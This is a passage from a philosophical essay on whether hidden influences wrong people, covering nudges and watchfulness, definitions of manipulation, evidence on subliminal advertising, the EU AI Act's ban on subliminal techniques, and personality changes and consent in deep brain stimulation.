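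The argument moves rather quickly from environmental facts to nudger facts. The diner can see that the salad is at eye level, which is an environmental fact, but the intention she is supposed to unmask is a nudger fact. Paying attention won't reveal that intention unless she also knows what eye-level placement does.

Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, describe watchfulness as a disposition somewhere between being oblivious and being fully aware. A watchful person can detect nudges that work against her aims, using whatever resources she has, without constantly scanning for them. A nudge can therefore be detectable even if no one has detected it. They think the cafeteria is not currently transparent to most people, because it takes some training to see what the arrangement is for.

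They also distinguish nudges by when a person can notice them. A man sees a picture of a fly in a urinal before it affects his aim. A driver brakes for a pothole and then realizes that someone painted it on the road. A patient who hears that 90 percent of people survive an operation, rather than that 10 percent die, may never realize that the wording affected her decision.

The painted pothole raises a problem for the criterion, which concerns a person's abilities while the influence is operating. The driver sees through the trick a second too late. Little is at stake, and he will know next time, but Ivanković and Engelen point out that being fooled even once is serious when someone is buying a house. How much it helps to notice afterwards seems to depend on what the person can still undo. A diner who realises at the till why he picked a salad can swap it, but a house buyer usually can't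 reverse the purchase.

Ivanković and Engelen consider four views of how watchful people should be:

- On the minimalist view, governments take people as they are and use only nudges that nearly everyone can spot. This would rule out the cafeteria.
- On the maximalist view, everyone trains to spot nearly everything. That is a lot to ask, and it may not work, since the psychologists Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found that framing effects are likely to persist even among careful thinkers. It would also waste one of the benefits of nudges, which is that they spare people's attention for more important decisions.
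- On the whistleblower view, a few experts keep watch and warn everyone else.
- On the democratic view, which they defend, citizens get a basic education in biases and a public registry of the nudges their government uses. They can debate the aims of these nudges, and experts still raise the alarm when necessary.

The democratic view is an account of when governments may nudge. It is more permissive than the criterion in one respect, because it counts the vigilance of society as a whole, whereas the criterion depends on what the particular subject can notice. An expert's knowledge helps a diner only once it reaches her. The registry helps more directly, since she can consult it herself, but she needs some reason to look.

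Ivanković and Engelen suggest where that reason might come from. They cite the bioethicist Yashar Saghai, who draws on evidence that people with firm enough preferences are likely to sense that something is off when a nudge pushes them the other way. This is more reassuring about the committed pie-eater than about the diner undecided between pie and salad, who gets no such warning and whose choice the placement is probably most likely to change.

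So the same counter may meet the noticing condition for one diner but not another. This seems right for an individual complaint, since small print that a lawyer understands may mean nothing to her client. But a policy can't vary from person to person, so it would have to use something like the political philosopher Andreas Schmidt's standard, which Ivanković and Engelen quote: whether a watchful person could detect the nudge and its purpose "with not unreasonable effort and understanding". Under a common standard, some people who can't in fact notice the nudge will count as though they could.

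### Manipulation as hidden influence

Some philosophers think that being hidden is what makes an influence manipulative. The best known are Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), and the criterion takes its definition of noticing from their paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. For example, they would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when those people felt worst.

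One reason for this view is that it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades us offers reasons, and someone who coerces us removes the alternatives, but in both cases we usually know what is going on. People who learn they were manipulated, by contrast, tend to feel played, as if they hadn't understood their own motives at the time.

The more important reason is that people can usually reflect on the influences they know about and take account of them in deciding what to do. Susser and colleagues use this to explain why people don't feel constantly manipulated, even though they are subject to countless influences all the time. A hidden influence doesn't enter into their deliberation, so it can lead them to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't their own.

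This harm doesn't depend on the outcome. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. He would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened. They think even well-meant manipulation makes people opaque to themselves in this way. They call the cafeteria plausibly manipulative for the same reason, though they allow that the benefits might justify it.

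They also doubt that simply notifying people would solve the problem. To neutralize manipulation, people would need to understand who is trying to influence them, with what strategy, and why (in De Marco and Douglas's terms, the effect and nudger facts). A notice short enough to read tends to leave these facts out, and most people can't take in a notice that covers everything.

### The guilt trip and the nurse

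In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill to argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. Mike doesn't need to hide any of this. Klenk adds that Janice would probably react the same way even if Mike admitted what he was doing.

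Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases like this, the person doing the guilting is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. That may be true of many guilt trips, but not of one that is open from the start and works anyway. They could still say that Mike pressures Janice rather than manipulates her, which would preserve their definition but depart somewhat from how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation".

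Defenders also cannot easily say that the victims in such cases are always unaware of something. Klenk also describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. She does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts. Zaire knows facts of all three kinds. Klenk's other examples of open manipulation include a rival who tempts a recovering alcoholic.

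Hiddenness isn't sufficient for manipulation either. You may fail to notice the influence of a nurse who assists in your operation because you aren't paying attention, but the nurse isn't trying to hide it and doesn't manipulate you. Klenk mentions this only in a footnote, because defenders of the thesis present hiddenness as a necessary condition.

All of this concerns the definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what manipulation is from when and why it is immoral. The awareness and resistibility criterion addresses only something like the moral question, about interventions on minds in general. Its defenders can agree that Mike manipulates Janice and that the hidden-influence thesis is false, but they still have to say whether he wrongs her.

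Janice notices what Mike is doing, so whether his guilt trip is wrongful under the criterion depends on her other abilities. Suppose the guilt is so strong that she can't travel, even though she thinks her father is being unfair. Then the guilt trip is wrongful if failing one condition is enough, but not if all three must fail. If she could have boarded the plane and put up with feeling bad for a while, she has all three abilities, and the guilt trip isn't wrongful on any reading of the criterion.

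Anyone who still thinks he acted badly needs another explanation, and Klenk's own account of manipulation may offer one. On that account, manipulators choose how to influence someone without caring whether their method shows her any reasons she may have to do what they want. Klenk doesn't think such carelessness is always wrong, but it might be wrong here. The criterion can allow for this, because it doesn't strictly rule out other grounds for objecting. But each additional ground makes the criterion less useful for clearing an intervention, because passing it would show only that one kind of objection fails.

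The nurse is a bigger problem for the criterion than the guilt trip, because the criterion does claim that failing certain conditions is enough for an objection. The original case may not count, since helping with an operation mostly affects the body and the patient has agreed to it. But suppose a nurse's steady voice calms a visitor in a waiting room, who couldn't easily have noticed the effect. The visitor fails the noticing condition, as in Douglas's perfume example, yet nobody has wronged him.

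A defender could require that the nurse intend the effect, but that doesn't help much because nurses often speak calmly on purpose. Requiring all three conditions to fail works better if the visitor could shake off the calm when he had reason to. On the scale reading, a defender can say that the influence is objectionable to a very small degree, but that still sounds odd.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, then an influence that the target uncovers was never manipulation. Whether a car salesperson manipulates a buyer by slyly appealing to his pride would depend on whether the buyer happens to see through it, though it ought to depend mainly on what the salesperson does. The requirement that manipulation be hidden might also suggest that victims are at fault for not being more alert, and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

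Luck is less of a problem for the criterion, which depends on what the buyer could easily have noticed. A well-hidden trick that he discovers by a fluke is still one he couldn't easily have noticed. But the verdict does depend on the buyer's abilities, so the same sly remark may be objectionable when the salesperson makes it to a trusting customer but not to a shrewd one. The natural response is to judge the attempt separately, as the law does with a burglar who finds the door locked. The criterion would then determine whether the buyer has suffered a wrongful influence, and some other principle would have to explain what is wrong with the attempt.

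## Subliminal advertising as a test of hidden influence

A subliminal stimulus, such as a word flashed on a screen too briefly to read, affects people who aren't aware of having perceived it. Ana's hidden image and Bovens's pictures of carrots are both examples. The evidence suggests that such images have very little effect, which makes them a good test of whether hiding an influence is enough to wrong someone.

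### The Vicary affair

On 12 September 1957, a market researcher named James Vicary called a press conference. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said he had spent six weeks that summer flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports that Vicary claimed popcorn sales rose by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent. Accounts differ on how long each flash lasted. Scientific American gives three milliseconds, while Appel gives a three-thousandth of a second, which is one-ninth as long.

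The claim caused alarm. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* credits Vance Packard's best seller of the same year, *The Hidden Persuaders*, with making the idea famous. Business Insider links the reaction to American fears of communism at the time. Several governments, including Britain's, restricted the technique.

Researchers then tried to reproduce the effect and couldn't. According to Business Insider, the cinema's manager had never heard of Vicary, the cinema had no device for flashing the slogans, and it was too small for the audience numbers in his report. Discover reports that in 1962 Vicary conceded only that he had collected too little data to mean anything, while Business Insider reports that he confessed to a hoax. Either way, there is no good evidence that a hidden slogan led anyone in Fort Lee to buy popcorn.

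The people who were angry in 1957 were probably reacting to something that never happened. If the whole test was a hoax, Vicary deceived the press and the public but did nothing to the minds of the people watching *Picnic*.

### Self-help tapes and iced tea

Later researchers ran the experiments that Vicary apparently hadn't. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Greenwald and colleagues studied 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. Each used a commercial tape that supposedly carried hidden messages for one of these purposes. Some tapes were mislabeled, so a person who thought she had a memory tape might have been listening to a self-esteem tape. Neither the participants nor the experimenters dealing with them knew which labels were false.

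This design separates the effect of the hidden message from the effect of the listener's expectations. If the message works, people whose tapes contain memory content should remember better regardless of the label, whereas any improvement caused by expectation should not depend on the content. After a month, neither kind of content had produced its advertised effect. Participants had improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem whichever tape they used, which the researchers attributed to a placebo effect, and more than a third wrongly believed they had improved in the area named on the label. The visible label seems to have misled people more than the hidden message influenced them.

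The tapes were supposed to produce a lasting change, but an advertiser may only need to influence one purchase. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, found some support for short-term effects. Two of their three studies used subliminal cues related to thirst, which influenced the behavior of thirsty people and made them more receptive to an advertisement that appealed to thirst.

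Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, tried the same approach with a brand. In one experiment, 61 volunteers looked for lower-case b's in strings of capital B's while a hidden message flashed 25 times. Some were shown "Lipton Ice", the name of an iced tea, and the others a meaningless string, "Npeic Tol". Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water that was about as well known and as thirst-quenching. In both of the paper's experiments, the brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice and to intend to drink it, but only if they were already thirsty. This is much less than Vicary claimed. The hidden name didn't make anyone thirsty, and the thirsty volunteers would presumably have wanted one of the two drinks anyway.

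Even this modest result is uncertain. If the 61 volunteers were divided evenly by brand name and by thirst, each group had only about fifteen people. Effects that appear only under a special condition also call for caution. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the once-famous claim that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Researchers who failed to reproduce the result often published their studies as discoveries of the conditions under which it holds. Large preregistered studies, in which researchers committed to their analyses in advance, later failed to find the effect. Those experiments used words that people could see, so they don't refute the findings about thirst. But the claim that a subliminal brand name works only on thirsty people also depends on a special condition, and it needed a larger test.

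Huestegge reports two experiments in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*. The first, with 230 people, compared high and low thirst, and a well-known drink brand with a meaningless word. Some of the results suggested that the brand name might have an effect. The second, with 146 people, therefore used only the condition in which the effect should have been strongest, making everyone as thirsty as possible. The brand name had no effect on what they chose. The report is a short conference abstract without effect sizes and doesn't rule out a small effect, but it carries more weight than the original study of 61 volunteers.

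These findings fit the summary by Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*. They write that researchers agree any effects are much weaker than people commonly assume, and that subliminal stimuli seem able to trigger an action only in someone who already intends it. They also report that the effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second. If that were true of brand names, it would be hard to see how flashing one could affect a choice made after the task. The evidence supports at most a slight, short-lived push toward one way of satisfying a desire that the person already has.

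### Warning people about messages they cannot see

A warning may help people resist any effect that hidden messages have. In *Warning*, Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues (2013) told some participants that subliminal advertisements were present, and the advertisements had less effect on those participants.

This was type disclosure, which means telling people that a kind of influence is in use. Token disclosure would have meant pointing out each flash as it happened. Bovens noted that a general announcement doesn't help anyone spot a particular image, but the warning still seems to have helped people. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that people who have been warned may put less trust in ideas that pop into their heads.

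Unlike the diner, who sees the salad but not its influence, a viewer in this position knows that someone is trying to influence her and roughly what the effect would be, but can't see the stimulus. Since knowing about the effect matters most, she arguably counts as having noticed the influence, even though she never notices an image.

This study supports only tentative conclusions. The Psychologist points out that the connection between the warning and the choice was obvious in this study, and that nobody knows how long a warning's effect lasts or how widely people would apply it. The advertisements also may not work at all, in which case the warning had nothing to weaken and the difference between the two groups was due to chance.

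### Whether a weak hidden influence wrongs anyone

Suppose that a cinema flashes subliminal messages during a film, as Vicary said he did, and that the effect is about as large as the thirst experiments suggested. Nadia is thirsty and would have bought water in the interval, but because of the flashes she buys a cola. Omar isn't thirsty and buys nothing, as he would have done anyway.

The flashes have made no difference to what Omar thinks or wants, so he has no complaint on any reading of the criterion. Nadia couldn't notice the flashes, but she could still ask herself whether she really felt like cola, and she could easily have put it back. The cinema's influence on her is therefore objectionable if failing one condition is enough, but acceptable if all three must fail.

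On the scale reading, using the flashes to switch Nadia from water to cola should be mildly objectionable, but the scale alone doesn't give that result. It measures how well she could notice, evaluate and resist the influence, and those abilities might have been exactly the same if the flashes had tipped her into buying a car. To treat the cola as the lesser matter, a defender must also consider how much the influence changed. The reading on which one failure is enough needs the same addition, because otherwise a switch from water to cola counts as just as wrong as a switch of political party. Douglas, who thinks subliminal imagery can infringe a right against mental interference, limits that right to significant changes.

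Many people would think the cinema has treated Omar badly too, along with the rest of the audience. Concealment alone can't explain this. If the projectionist flashed "Npeic Tol" instead, as a private joke, the audience would be just as unaware, but it's hard to see what anyone could complain about. Concealment seems to matter here only when it hides an attempt to influence people.

A better explanation is that a cinema may act wrongly by trying to get past its audience's judgment, even if it fails, just as a burglar acts wrongly even if he finds the door locked. This doesn't make the criterion redundant, because an attempt is wrong only if success would have been wrong, and we still need to explain why it would have been wrong.

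It also makes the verdict depend on what the advertiser believes. An advertiser who thinks hidden slogans can send people to the popcorn stand even if they don't want popcorn is attempting something serious. A second advertiser, who has read the thirst experiments, may hope only to shift thirsty people from one drink to another. If an influence is objectionable only when all three conditions fail, the second advertiser is attempting nothing objectionable, since people like Nadia could still evaluate and resist the result.

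Risk explains some of what is left. In 1957 nobody knew how strong the technique was, so using it on an unsuspecting audience would have been reckless. Even a weak influence can add up. If a hidden message changes the purchase of one viewer in ten thousand, broadcasting it to ten million people changes a thousand purchases, and none of those thousand people can find out that they were affected. The effects may also fall on the wrong people. If subliminal messages work only on those who already want something, a hidden beer brand might have the most effect on people who are trying not to drink.

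But the objection from risk gets weaker as evidence accumulates that the technique does little, and most people's disapproval probably doesn't weaken as much. So the main wrong in a case like Omar's seems to be the attempt, and the risk affects how serious that wrong is. Nadia may also have a small complaint about the influence itself.

### Techniques "beyond a person's consciousness"

European law now contains two quite different rules on subliminal influence. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits some uses of "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", along with purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

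1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The resulting behavior causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

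The Act doesn't define "subliminal". A narrow definition covers only stimuli that the person is unaware of. Bermúdez and colleagues, writing about an earlier draft of the Act, prefer a broad definition, under which she may see the stimulus but is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works, or its effects. Their examples include advertisements tailored to a personality profile that software has inferred from someone's online activity. The Commission's guidelines use very similar wording, and their examples range from images that flash by during a video to software that distorts a user's sense of time. An ordinary nudge could count as subliminal under the broad definition if an AI system delivered it.

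The third and fourth conditions exclude most of what the second covers. The guidelines require a substantial impact on behavior, and they describe their examples of subliminal techniques as "not necessarily prohibited". If an AI system chose the moment to flash a drink brand at Nadia, it would be using a subliminal technique, but her switching from water to cola would be neither a material distortion nor a significant harm.

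This partly answers an early critic, Grady (2022), who argued in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* that the ban rested on unfounded fears of mind control, was unnecessary given other laws, and would hold back legitimate products. Grady has the stronger case on flashing images. But a technique that barely works is unlikely to meet the last two conditions, so the ban would probably not stop a company from using one. The ban matters more for influences that would be both hidden and strong. Bermúdez and colleagues mention a hypothetical case from the Commission's early briefings, in which an inaudible sound in a truck's cab keeps the driver on the road for longer than is safe.

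Two of the Commission's examples show that the Act doesn't treat concealment as a wrong in itself. One is an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The Commission doesn't regard it as manipulative if the app is open about the techniques and users freely agree to them. That fits the exemption for influences that the subject agreed to in advance. The other is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because it isn't likely to cause significant harm, and the example doesn't mention consent to the hidden techniques. The chatbot resembles the barista who secretly lifts a customer's mood, and Douglas and Forsberg judge that the barista wrongs the customer. So an influence can be lawful under Article 5(1)(a) and still be objectionable under the criterion.

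The rule for television is much stricter. Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The ban doesn't depend on distortion or harm. A drink company that slipped a hidden slogan into a television advertisement would break this rule even if the slogan led no viewer to buy anything. Consumer law falls between the two. It prohibits a commercial practice only if the practice is likely to distort an average consumer's decision, but it doesn't require significant harm.

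So concealment is enough for a ban in television advertising but not under the AI Act. The difference may have more to do with the practical effects of each rule than with a disagreement about what is wrong. Advertisers lose almost nothing by giving up hidden frames, and under a flat ban regulators don't have to prove that a particular frame worked. The AI Act applies far more widely, to many kinds of software, and a company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason for reading the prohibitions narrowly.

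Companies have had to comply with the AI Act's prohibition on subliminal techniques since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines two days later, but they aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act. The official amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keep this prohibition and add others on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

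## Deep brain stimulation and changes the patient does not notice

Deep brain stimulation is almost the opposite of a hidden slogan in a film, which reaches people without their consent and hardly affects them. The patient agrees to the treatment, knows the device is there, and may be able to walk or speak clearly again because of it. But the stimulation can also change his character or tastes in ways he doesn't notice, and he may then judge the change by preferences that the stimulation gave him.

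In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. The generator sends electrical pulses that alter the activity of neurons near the electrodes. Clinicians set the strength, length and frequency of the pulses by radio. Patients get a simpler controller that works within limits the clinician has chosen, as Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) explain in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*. The treatment is mainly used for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, though doctors also use it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and have tried it for depression and anorexia. Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, notes that nobody fully understands how it works, so clinicians adjust the settings by trial and error.

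### A mania and a taste for Johnny Cash

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known case. Three years after receiving a stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease, a 62-year-old man entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. A mood stabilizer didn't relieve it. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make his own decisions. His doctors found no setting that controlled his motor symptoms without causing mania. When they adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his motor symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

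The doctors gave him the choice while he was off stimulation and competent. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move around. He chose the ward, and they had him committed there.

While manic, he presumably still knew that he had a stimulator, but he lacked insight into what it was doing to him. Knowing that a device is running is little help without that insight. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's disease* (2024), a systematic review, lists mania among the most common psychiatric disorders after stimulation of the region where this man had his electrodes.

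*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a milder change in Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Within six months of treatment, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). Around that time he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, dropping the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and the Dutch songs he had listened to for decades. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favorites and, as the researchers put it, "unconsciously ignored" Cash.

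Mr. B. knew that he had a new taste and even connected it with his treatment, but he seems not to have noticed when his old taste returned. He was also badly placed to evaluate the new taste, because people judge whether a singer is worth hearing by how much they enjoy the music, and the stimulation had apparently changed what he enjoyed. He would have been in the same position if the stimulation had changed something more serious than his liking for Johnny Cash, such as how much he cared about his wife.

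Roskies recounts the case of a professional woman who had fought her Parkinson's disease energetically for years. After 18 months of deep brain stimulation, she moved better but had stopped working and lost interest in her family. This may be partly because she no longer saw herself as battling a disease. If so, the stimulation changed her partly by improving her movement, and any other effective treatment might have done the same.

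### What relatives see

Single cases can't show how often such changes happen or how often patients miss them. If patients do miss them, the people they live with should report changes that the patients don't.

In some studies of Parkinson's patients, other people reported changes after deep brain stimulation that the patients themselves did not report. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (2023) reports that patients, caregivers and clinicians rated the patient's personality similarly before surgery. Afterwards, caregivers and clinicians reported a significant worsening, while the patients' self-ratings did not change significantly. The gap was wide for apathy, disinhibition and planning. In *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan and colleagues (2017) describe a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 patients before surgery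 and three months after it. Relatives thought the patients had become worse at considering consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed pattern in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. They asked 17 patients and their close relatives how the patient had changed since starting stimulation. Twelve patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less outgoing, and 11 patients and 14 relatives reported more anxiety and emotional instability. But the groups disagreed about agreeableness, which covers traits such as helpfulness and trust. Eight patients thought theirs had increased, while seven relatives thought the patient's had decreased.

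A gap between two ratings doesn't show which is wrong. A husband who can suddenly go out by himself may seem reckless to a wife who has spent years looking after him. The 2023 study offers some support for the relatives because the clinicians agreed with them, but the clinicians may have relied partly on what the relatives told them.

The neuroethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the debate about stimulation and personality rests on very little direct evidence. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes Following DBS* emphasizes, in discussing their critique, that Parkinson's disease itself damages brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgment. A patient who becomes apathetic after surgery might have become apathetic anyway. Doctors also usually reduce a patient's dopamine medication after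 surgery, which can also affect personality. Randomized trials could separate these causes, but *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of them as a general limitation of the research.

Better data have since appeared and are fairly reassuring. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three of their personal characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and a care partner then rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it. Among the 49 pairs who finished, both patients' and partners' average ratings rose. At six months, patients reported 38 sizeable gains and 5 sizeable losses,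 and partners reported 37 and 5. In each set of ratings, the losses occurred in only four patients.

Although the totals were similar, partners reported one loss of a caring trait and one of a cheerful or sociable trait, while no patient reported losing either kind. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance. The method would also miss any change that nobody had thought to fear, such as a sudden passion for country music. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the stimulation caused the gains. Still, it is the strongest of these studies because it followed patients forward in time, and it counts against the idea that stimulation commonly damages people's characters without their noticing. A minority of patients may well miss changes that are obvious to their families.

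Patients may also be poorly prepared to look for such changes. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a 2020 study by Thomson, based on interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after. They seemed to have limited awareness that personality change was a risk.

### Judging a change by the standards it altered

A patient may notice a change and say she is happy with it. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, think that what matters ethically is whether patients experience such changes as disruptive or liberating. That is usually a sensible question. But stimulation can affect the patient's answer as well as the trait she is asked about, and when it does, her approval proves little.

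A patient's approval of a change caused by deep brain stimulation is weak evidence that the change serves her earlier values if she would probably have approved anyway. Suppose her clinician thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the change serves those values. If stimulation makes people so content that 90 percent approve either way, her approval should not change his estimate. If 90 percent approve of changes that serve their earlier values and 60 percent approve of changes that don't, her approval raises the probability only from 50 to 60 percent. Her disapproval would be more informative. It would raise the probability that the change does not serve her earlier values to 80 percent, because 40 percent of people object to changes that don't serve their earlier values, while only 10 percent object to changes that do. When a treatment tends to make people satisfied, their complaints therefore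 deserve more weight than their satisfaction.

To meet the evaluation condition, a person must still be able to reason about an influence, and she needs standards that the influence hasn't simply brought into line with itself. The manic patient had lost the ability to reason. Mr. B. could reason perfectly well, but his enjoyment of music, the standard he would naturally use, had shifted.

An influence can change someone's standards without being suspect. Having a child or getting a good education does this, and people who approve of the result afterwards usually aren't fooling themselves. These changes may differ from suspect ones because people can think about them as they happen and keep some of their old values, which they can use to criticize the new ones. This is a matter of degree, and many upbringings would give people little chance to do either.

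The harder problem is whose standards should count. The patient's standards from before treatment are appealing because the stimulation can't have altered them. The case of the man who chose the psychiatric ward seems to support using them, since his doctors relied on what he wanted when unstimulated, but he made that choice after three years of treatment, so his unstimulated self wasn't simply his earlier self. His decision had authority because he was competent when he made it. Roskies adds that, as far as she could determine, nobody gave him the option of deciding while he was manic.

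Pugh and colleagues describe a contrasting hypothetical case. Betty has severe anorexia and agrees to deep brain stimulation, which improves her eating. Later she becomes reluctant to continue because she embraces anorexia as part of who she is. One could argue that her refusal comes from values that are symptoms of her anorexia, and that she judges better when stimulated. One could also argue that stimulating her against the wishes she has without stimulation would seriously violate her freedom.

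Theories of autonomy differ on such cases. In what Pugh and colleagues call internalist theories, a desire is Betty's own if she endorses it on reflection, so she is autonomous if she reflects under stimulation and endorses her desire to eat. In externalist theories, where the desire came from also matters. In one version, the desire isn't hers if she would reject it after thinking about how she acquired it.

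The externalist test seems to fit the evaluation condition better, but it works only if the person considering the desire's history hasn't been altered by the intervention. A patient already under the influence of the stimulation may learn exactly how she got the desire and not mind at all.

The mental side effects of deep brain stimulation typically disappear when the current stops, so doctors can ask a patient the same question with the stimulation on and off. If she gives the same answer both times, it doesn't matter which state's standards count. If her answers differ and she is competent in only one state, her answer in that state should probably prevail. If she is competent in both, the criterion doesn't settle the matter. Requiring approval in both states would prevent an intervention from being justified solely by the approval it produces, but it would also block Betty's recovery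 if her illness made her refuse it.

### Telling the patient about the device, or about each time it acts

Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, discuss a series of invented cases about implants and consent. TRICK stands for transparency, rationality, irresistibility and "consent kinetics". They start with NeuroGuard, an imaginary epilepsy implant that detects the brain activity that precedes a seizure and stops it with electrical pulses. Maria, who has the implant, uses an app that tells her whenever the device is about to act, and she can easily veto it. She has far fewer seizures and more control over her life, so the implant seems to increase her autonomy.

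In Stealth Mode, a scientist called Maya has the same implant, but learning that a seizure is coming makes her almost as helpless as the seizure would. After long discussions with her medical team, she switches off the notifications. The device now acts on her brain without notifying her, and Kiener and Douglas think this too can promote her autonomy.

Kiener and Douglas use the case to distinguish type disclosure, which means telling a patient that she has a brain implant that prevents seizures, from token disclosure, which means telling her each time it acts. On their view, type disclosure comes first because without it she can't refuse the treatment or stop it. Token disclosure is worthwhile only when it helps the particular patient. It can cause anxiety or overwhelm her with information, and letting a patient control each intervention can also be dangerous. In another of their cases,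 Daniel finds a setting that makes him profoundly calm and keeps turning it up until pursuing calm takes over his life. They also allow doctors to delay disclosing some details, as long as they eventually disclose them.

When Stealth Mode is on, Maya can't notice, evaluate or resist any particular intervention, so she would fail all three conditions if the criterion applied only to those moments. The interventions still pass because the criterion exempts influences that the subject agreed to in advance. Maya understood the trade-off, and she can turn the notifications back on.

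The usefulness of type disclosure depends on how the intervention is described. Mr. B. knew that he had electrodes in his brain to treat his disorder, but that gave him no reason to expect a change in his taste in music. Token disclosure would not have helped him much either if it had meant reporting every pulse, since his stimulator delivered 185 pulses a second, or about 16 million a day if it ran continuously. A warning that stimulation can alter what people enjoy would have been more informative, as perhaps would a message whenever somebody changed the settings.

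A description of what a device does can also go out of date. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, imagine a patient with depression whose implant learns from her brain activity and adjusts itself. She knows this and consented on the understanding that the device would imitate the effects of antidepressants. After several months, the software starts stimulating her brain's reward circuits instead. This averts a depressive episode but also makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Tesink and colleagues say her consent arguably didn't cover this, much as consent to one operation doesn't entitle a surgeon to perform another while the patient is under anaesthetic.

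On their account, whether the device infringes her rights depends on whether it counts as a moral agent separate from her. The criterion applies without settling that question, because it depends only on the patient's abilities. She might easily notice the euphoria but find it hard to evaluate, since few euphoric people are inclined to question how they feel.

### Consent that the device helps to produce

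In Persuasive Partner, NeuroGuard protects a student called Alex by making him want to do what will prevent a seizure. If he has been studying too long, it stimulates circuits associated with fatigue, and he feels a strong urge to rest. If a room is too loud, it makes him instinctively look for somewhere quieter. He finds these urges hard to resist. Kiener and Douglas still think the device tends to promote his autonomy, because it serves his own goal of staying healthy and works when a gentler prompt would have failed. They conclude that being hard to resist is an imperfect sign that an influence threatens autonomy.

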